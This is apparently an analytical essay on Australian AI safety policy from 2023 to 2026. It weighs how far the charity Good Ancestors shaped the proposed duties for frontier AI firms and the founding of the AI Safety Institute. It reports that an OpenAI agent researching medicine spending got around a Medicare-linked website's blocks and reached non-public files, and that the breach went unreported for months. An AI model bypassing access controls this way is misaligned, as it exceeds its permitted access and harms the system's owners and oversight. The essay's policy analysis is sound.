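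The charity did not explain how it found the 64 participants when it cited the figures to the government, so it is unclear how far the result extends beyond them. People who agree to help an AI safety charity study AI threats probably worry about those threats more than their colleagues do. Answering the question also requires expertise in both AI and Australian law, and a machine learning researcher may know little about the law, while a lawyer may misjudge what models can do. The Stress Test is reasonable evidence that informed people saw a problem, but it doesn't show that disclosure and incident reporting were the solution.

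### Objections and replies

The government's main objection was that Australia could adapt the laws it already had. In *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan that Ayres's department published in December 2025, it promised to update laws and introduce "targeted laws where needed". The plan set aside the idea of a standalone AI Act. The government's April 2026 reply to the Senate inquiry classed AI with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. On that view, a hospital regulator should deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks.

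Good Ancestors replied in its consumer law submission that technology-neutral rules may give little practical protection from AI, because the businesses they cover often cannot inspect the models they use. This is a strong argument for duties on developers but a weaker one for a single Act, since the charity's own April submission proposed improving an existing infrastructure law.

Rules could also deter investment. Good Ancestors answered that Australia would be aligning itself with the European Union and California, which already require some incident reporting. Companies that report in California could presumably meet a similar Australian requirement at little extra cost. US retaliation is a harder problem. Most frontier companies are American, and a US government might tolerate a rule from California but treat the same rule from Australia as a trade barrier. Australia could cite the European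 and Californian precedents in such a dispute, but they might not prevent one.

In their 2024 dissent for the Liberal–National Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted a framework to protect cyber security, national security and democratic institutions without sacrificing AI's economic opportunities. The April submission met those conditions better than the AI Act did, because it proposed adding narrow duties to a national security law.

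Some scholars were more concerned with harms that AI was already causing. In a July 2026 commentary, ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, wanted more government leadership on misinformation, deepfakes, propaganda and unsafe health apps, as well as on public security. Good Ancestors had already connected the two concerns in 2023, when it argued that a process for restricting fake-nude apps could become a model for handling more dangerous systems. Such a process works for products a government can identify and ban, but it helps less with misinformation, which people can produce using ordinary, legal chatbots.

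Others thought the catastrophic risks were too remote to regulate. According to Good Ancestors Policy, a key federal adviser told a public meeting in 2023 that worrying about them was like the Wright brothers planning how to regulate a colony on Mars. The charity objected that this implied advanced AI was about 150 years away. It cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though that figure doesn't show when the experts thought this might happen. The adviser's comparison looked much less convincing by 2026, when an AI agent got past the blocks on an Australian government website.

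### From the National AI Plan to the Medicare breach

The government changed course before it knew about that incident. It had preferred voluntary guidance to a comprehensive Act, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In mid-July 2026, however, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised legally backed national AI standards and a new Office of AI in his department to draft them. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government expected to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027.

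Most of the July promises did not concern frontier safety. Albanese concentrated on data centres' energy use and on payment for artists and writers whose work trains AI models. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton presented the standards as building on the government's existing expectations for data centres. Days later, the Australian Government added a list of safety priorities. The most relevant was a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their products for safety and address potential harm in advance. The others covered privacy, workplaces, consumer protection and automated decisions by government. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent.

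On 20 August both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The following month OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had broken into a website linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The breach had happened on 18 June. According to the government's account in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around the site's blocks and reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said the model had obtained no personal details. The data were aggregated and have since become public.

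The delay stood out more because the damage was minor. An American company's agent had entered an Australian government system, and the government had heard nothing for about three months. A reporting duty would have shortened only the part of that delay after OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. It also would not have fixed slow handling within the government, which the emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest added to the delay.

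Pressure for rules then grew quickly. On 12 October the joint committee sent Albanese early advice, described in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Both ideas were more intrusive than anything in Good Ancestors' April submission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

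Committee co-chair Jonno Duniam came from the opposition Liberal Party, so support for tighter rules now crossed party lines. But The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government had been accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference. If the accusation was right, the letter is weaker evidence of parliament's independent view.

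### The November proposals

On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the Institute would carry out the independent safety assessments. The proposals overlap heavily with what Good Ancestors had supported in April:

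| Good Ancestors, April 2026 | Government, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose how they manage risks | Companies publish safety and security frameworks |
| Developers disclose each model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and test results | No separate duty announced |
| The Institute and others test models against developers' claims | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Companies report failures, security incidents and near misses, perhaps voluntarily at first | Companies must report incidents rapidly; no mention of near misses |
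| The minister can restrict a risky product across an infrastructure sector | The regulator can penalise companies that break the rules |
| No equivalent request | Companies maintain security controls throughout development and deployment |
| No equivalent request | Companies take responsibility for managing serious model risks |
| No equivalent request | Companies keep up with standards as the technology changes |

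The government went further on incident reporting than the voluntary scheme Good Ancestors would have accepted as a start. A voluntary scheme would have left OpenAI free to wait until September. The government may have done less than the charity wanted on disclosure, because a company can publish a general framework without revealing how a particular model performed in tests.

The government proposed the ministerial power in the table, and Good Ancestors supported it. The power would have done little about the Medicare breach, because it restricts products that infrastructure operators buy or use, and OpenAI's agent came in from outside.

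On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted all of them. The Institute took part in the review, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review's third recommendation was to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents, which is weaker than the duty Albanese announced. Another was to look at reforming the criminal law, possibly with an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. This resembles the charity's 2023 demand for developer liability, with criminal penalties added.

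The breach, the obvious rival explanation for the overlap, cannot account for the July promise of standards, which came two months before OpenAI's disclosure. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) treats the breach as strengthening an effort already under way. The breach explains the reporting duty much better. By 25 September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the planned laws might require companies to report security breaches by their products. Good Ancestors had asked for incident reporting seven weeks before the agent entered the portal, which reflects well on its judgement, but a government would have turned to a reporting duty after such a breach even if it had never read the submission.

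The duties to publish frameworks and allow independent evaluation are harder to trace to the breach, since neither would have revealed to Australia what the agent had done in June. They are more likely to reflect the campaign's ideas. But officials could have taken both ideas from elsewhere, since several AI companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, and other governments and safety groups had been discussing independent testing for years.

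The joint committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, in late November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee backed an AI safety regulator, something Albanese had already announced, and a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. None of this is law yet. The government has promised more consultation before it releases further details. When it announced the duties, it had not set penalty amounts, estimated compliance costs or named a date for the bill.

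## How far did the 2025 Safety Institute reflect their campaign?

A year before Albanese proposed duties for frontier AI companies, his government agreed to the other main request in the 2025 open letter, an AI safety institute. Good Ancestors had described the kind of institute it wanted in its 2024 submission to the Senate inquiry, a January 2025 budget submission, and an April 2025 article by Sadler.

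### The institute the charity wanted

Good Ancestors' summary of its Senate submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, lists three functions for the institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving research into the safety of frontier systems, and working with its counterparts abroad. This fairly narrow design focused on the most capable models and on two dangers in particular, misuse and loss of control.

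In January 2025 Good Ancestors made an economic case for the same body in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* to the Treasury, asking for between $8 million and $50 million a year. It argued that AI could be worth $45 billion to $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, but that 69% of Australians were apprehensive about the technology and their distrust was slowing adoption. Citing the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association, it said the annual value of AI in 2030 could differ by 156% between fast and slow adoption. Good Ancestors argued that an institute would raise trust, and so bring some of that value forward. It said an institute would also help Australian companies sell AI assurance, meaning products and services that check whether AI systems are safe. It expected the world market for assurance to reach $276 billion by 2030, a figure that Australians for AI Safety had earlier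 given in US dollars.

The charity calculated that its request was between 0.001% and 0.1% of the yearly economic benefit. The arithmetic works if you divide the smallest request by the largest benefit, and the largest request by the smallest. But that benefit is the value of AI adoption as a whole, and the summary has no estimate of how much of it depends on an institute. The trust argument got some support in November 2025, when 90% of respondents in a University of Queensland survey said they would trust AI more if Australia had such an institute, though they were again predicting their own reactions.

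Sadler argued for an institute on security grounds in *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (The Strategist, 2025). He wrote that the United States was deregulating its technology companies, which made American laboratories less likely to deal with dangerous capabilities at the source. He also argued that Australia needed its own expertise because other countries could use its dependence on them as a bargaining chip.

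He also explained why an institute would be easier to get than an AI Act. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained to President Trump about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. An institute would not risk a trade dispute. This was a good forecast, since the government created the institute and set aside the Act.

### What the government created

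Ayres and Charlton announced the new body on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. They said it would assess emerging AI capabilities, publish research, work with foreign institutes and advise on where laws needed updating. This work covers all three functions the charity had called for. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute also describes testing of new models, research on how to measure their risks, and joint exercises with an international network of similar bodies.

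The ministers also said the Institute would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, which made it sound like an enforcement agency. But in its April 2026 reply to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government stated that the Institute "will not be a regulator". This was not a loss for the campaign, which had always wanted the binding rules to come from a separate law. The regulator that Albanese promised in November 2026, reported in Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), is also a new body.

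The Institute's position in government is further from what Sadler wanted. He had told the Senate that the National AI Centre's job of promoting AI competed with safety. The Institute is part of the industry department, under the minister responsible for AI adoption, and works closely with the Centre, which turns the Institute's findings into guidance for businesses. It has its own staff and mission but is not independent of the department.

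The Institute's remit is also wider than the campaign asked for. ABC News (2026) reported that the Institute must cover "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when others use AI. Downstream harms include those in workplaces, finance, consumer products and government services. In the campaign's press release on the day of the announcement, Alexander Saeri had asked for a mission statement centred on frontier risks and said the Institute must concentrate on severe or catastrophic harm.

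In late 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), 58% wanted the Institute to work on both catastrophic risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias, 31% wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks, and 11% wanted it to work on the broader problems alone. The government's choice of a wide remit was therefore closer to the majority view in the charity's own survey than to Saeri's view. But a wide remit costs more, and the Institute did not get much money.

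### The budget

The government provided A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Both annual amounts are slightly less than A$8 million, the lowest sum Good Ancestors had asked for.

Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, converted the budgets of three other institutes into Australian dollars:

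| Country | Funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | About A$115 million, if spread over four years |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | About A$11 million |
| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | About A$10 million |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | About A$7.5 million |

The campaign put the British budget at £66 million a year, or roughly A$130 million, so Britain spends at least 15 times as much as Australia on either figure. The gap with Canada is small, and Australia spends slightly more per head. But population is a poor guide to what an institute needs, because a small country has to test the same models as a large one. Sharing the work with Britain and Canada can save some of that cost, but it also leaves Australia dependent on them, which Sadler had warned against.

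Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who had long wanted an institute, told the ABC that the Safety Institute would struggle to give meaningful support and advice at this level of funding. Weatherall, a law professor, reported strong support for a much larger budget at a forum on AI safety in July 2026. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, proposed up to $100 million a year, twice the top of the charity's range.

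More than half of the professionals in the charity's survey said they would not take a job at the Institute if it had less than $10 million a year. If they had all held to that, the Institute would have lost much of its potential workforce. But Cyber Daily does not explain how Good Ancestors chose the respondents, and people who might work at an institute have an interest in its being well funded. Failure First, a site about AI safety research, says the same survey found that 77% recommended at least $25 million a year, but that figure is second-hand and deserves less weight. Respondents were not bound by their answers, and the Institute has since recruited experienced people.

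### Staff and early work

Ayres had expected the Institute to be running early in 2026. Its first general manager, Kate Conroy, started in May, and by July it was, according to Charlton, in its first month of operations. Conroy is a philosopher and air force reservist who has worked on the ethics of autonomous systems and helped write the national framework for governments' use of AI.

Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland had also said in the campaign's release that he wanted a leader focused on frontier AI who had "credibility in Silicon Valley". Conroy's career has mostly been in Australian universities, government and defence. But she has studied what happens when the military hands parts of its decisions to machines, which is relevant to loss of control.

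In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton said the Institute's team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. He also announced that Paul Salmon would lead its research on safety science. Salmon had been an early signatory of the 2025 letter, so at least one person who called for an institute now works there. Good Ancestors had encouraged qualified Australians to apply for the jobs and offered to help them with practical obstacles. It has no formal relationship with the Institute.

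Charlton said the Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners, but did not name the models or give results. He also described two research projects. The first, with the Gradient Institute, a Sydney research organisation, is studying the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Each agent may behave acceptably on its own, but a false statement or malicious instruction can pass from one to the next, and no single company can see the whole chain. The second, led by the national science agency CSIRO with British partners, examines how people can supervise and check very capable systems at scale. Charlton expected results by the end of 2026.

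These projects are close to what the campaign had in mind. They also partly address Jay's criticisms in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. Jay, who had asked for an institute in his own Senate submission, complained that the April reply ignored loss of control, and he wanted the Institute to do technical research as well as evaluations. His other complaint, that the slow start and small budget did not match the size of the risks, still applies.

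### Did the campaign make the difference?

When the government announced the Institute, Sadler said it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" by the hundreds of people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of parliament. He shared the credit widely, but this is a strong claim, because it implies that without their effort Australia would have had no institute, or at least not this one in November 2025.

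The match between what the campaign requested and what the government created is weak evidence of the campaign's influence. Safety institutes do evaluation, research and international cooperation, so officials could have copied all three from Britain without reading the charity's submission. Adopting ideas specific to the campaign would be better evidence, but the government mostly did not follow its supporters' distinctive preferences, such as a narrow focus on frontier AI and a leader known in Silicon Valley.

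Charlton told the July forum that safety was the "enabler" of AI's benefits because people would not use what they did not trust, and he compared AI with aircraft, which need certification before they fly. The campaign had used the same argument and comparison in its 2025 letter. But both are common in debates about technology, and the Institute already existed when Charlton spoke.

### What ministers said

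Ministers mainly attributed their decision to the 2024 summit in Seoul, and neither Charlton nor Ayres credited a campaigner. Speaking to reporters beside Ayres in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" at the summit and was now delivering. Ayres also called it a commitment, and repeated in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* that Australia had "signed up to" an institute in Seoul.

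This was the campaign's reading of Seoul. The Declaration's wording is weaker, but the campaign had been telling the government since August 2024 that it amounted to a promise. The Institute's website is worded more cautiously than the ministers' statements, and describes a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety. Perhaps the ministers' speaking notes drew on the campaign's version. Or Husic may have given a firmer commitment in Seoul than the published texts record, as Good Ancestors claimed in 2025. Ministers also like to present new spending as a promise kept, and might have described Seoul this way without the campaign's influence.

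News reports add little about the decision. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) called the Institute a pre-election Labor promise. The campaign's scorecard had recorded no clear Labor position three days before the vote, so the writer probably meant Seoul as well. ACS, the professional association for information technology, reported that the announcement followed years of advocacy by "numerous industry experts, bodies, and some politicians". It quoted Sadler among several people welcoming the news, but did not single out his group as the cause.

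### Timing and contact

Australians for AI Safety sent Ayres its letter on his first day as minister, and he announced the Institute about six months later. At the press conference, he said work on it had taken place over the previous few months. The letter therefore arrived at a useful time, while the new minister was forming his plans. But nobody has published a reply to the letter or a departmental brief that draws on it.

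A week before the government announced the Institute, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) published a report recommending one. In *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), ATSE's chief executive, Kylie Walker, was pleased to see the government "take up ATSE's recommendation". The government had been preparing the Institute for months, so it can't have got the idea from that report, although ATSE may have shared its views earlier. Good Ancestors has a better claim to have influenced the decision because it had been asking publicly for more than a year, but asking first doesn't prove that it did.

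The best documented link is that Pocock had quoted Sadler in parliament in support of a national AI safety centre. But the government did not respond to Pocock until April 2026, more than four months after it announced the Institute. The response therefore shows that the two ideas matched, but not whether Pocock's recommendation had any effect on the decision. It does not name Good Ancestors, but this means little because governments rarely credit lobbyists in such documents.

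### What would have happened anyway

Australia had good reasons to create an institute even without a campaign. Several friendly countries already had one, and Australia was a founding member of the network that connected them. The Gradient Institute counted three testing exercises with that network in 2025, before the Australian institute opened. These exercises show that Australia was already being drawn into the work, but also that it could take part through a research organisation and delay paying for an institute.

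Australians for AI Safety named several other groups that wanted an institute, including youth groups, Electronic Frontiers Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute and the Business Council of Australia. The Business Council represents large companies, and its support probably mattered a good deal to ministers who wanted to raise productivity. Dudley-Nicholson, in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, reported that unions and Microsoft welcomed the announcement, but this doesn't show that they had asked for an institute. Good Ancestors may also have persuaded some of these groups, in which case their support would be partly due to its work.

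The change of minister may have mattered more than any of them. Husic held the job for a year after Seoul without creating an institute, and spent much of that time on mandatory guardrails, which he said in January 2025 were in the final stages. After the election the government lost its enthusiasm for binding rules, while Husic, by then a backbencher, kept calling for an AI Act. An institute let ministers respond to people worried about AI without placing new duties on companies. It was also cheap and politically safe. Even the opposition's spokesman, Alex Hawke, attacked the government for "dithering" rather than for setting up an institute.

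If this explanation is right, the campaign may have contributed in a way it did not entirely intend. By asking for both an institute and an Act, it helped make the institute look like the moderate option, so ministers could grant that request and still refuse the Act. Sadler himself had pointed out that the institute was the easier of the two.

The year of inaction under Husic is the best argument that the campaign mattered. Seoul and the foreign institutes were not enough by themselves to make Australia act, and Good Ancestors was one of the few groups that kept reminding the government of what it had endorsed. Its campaign probably made an institute somewhat more likely, or brought it forward. But Australia's allies were setting up institutes and business supported the idea, so Australia would quite likely have created one within a few years anyway. That makes the stronger version of Sadler's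 claim hard to accept.

Government records may hold better evidence. The industry department must have briefed Ayres on the Institute between May and November 2025, and those briefs would show which proposals officials compared and whose figures they used. Cabinet records normally stay closed for 20 years.
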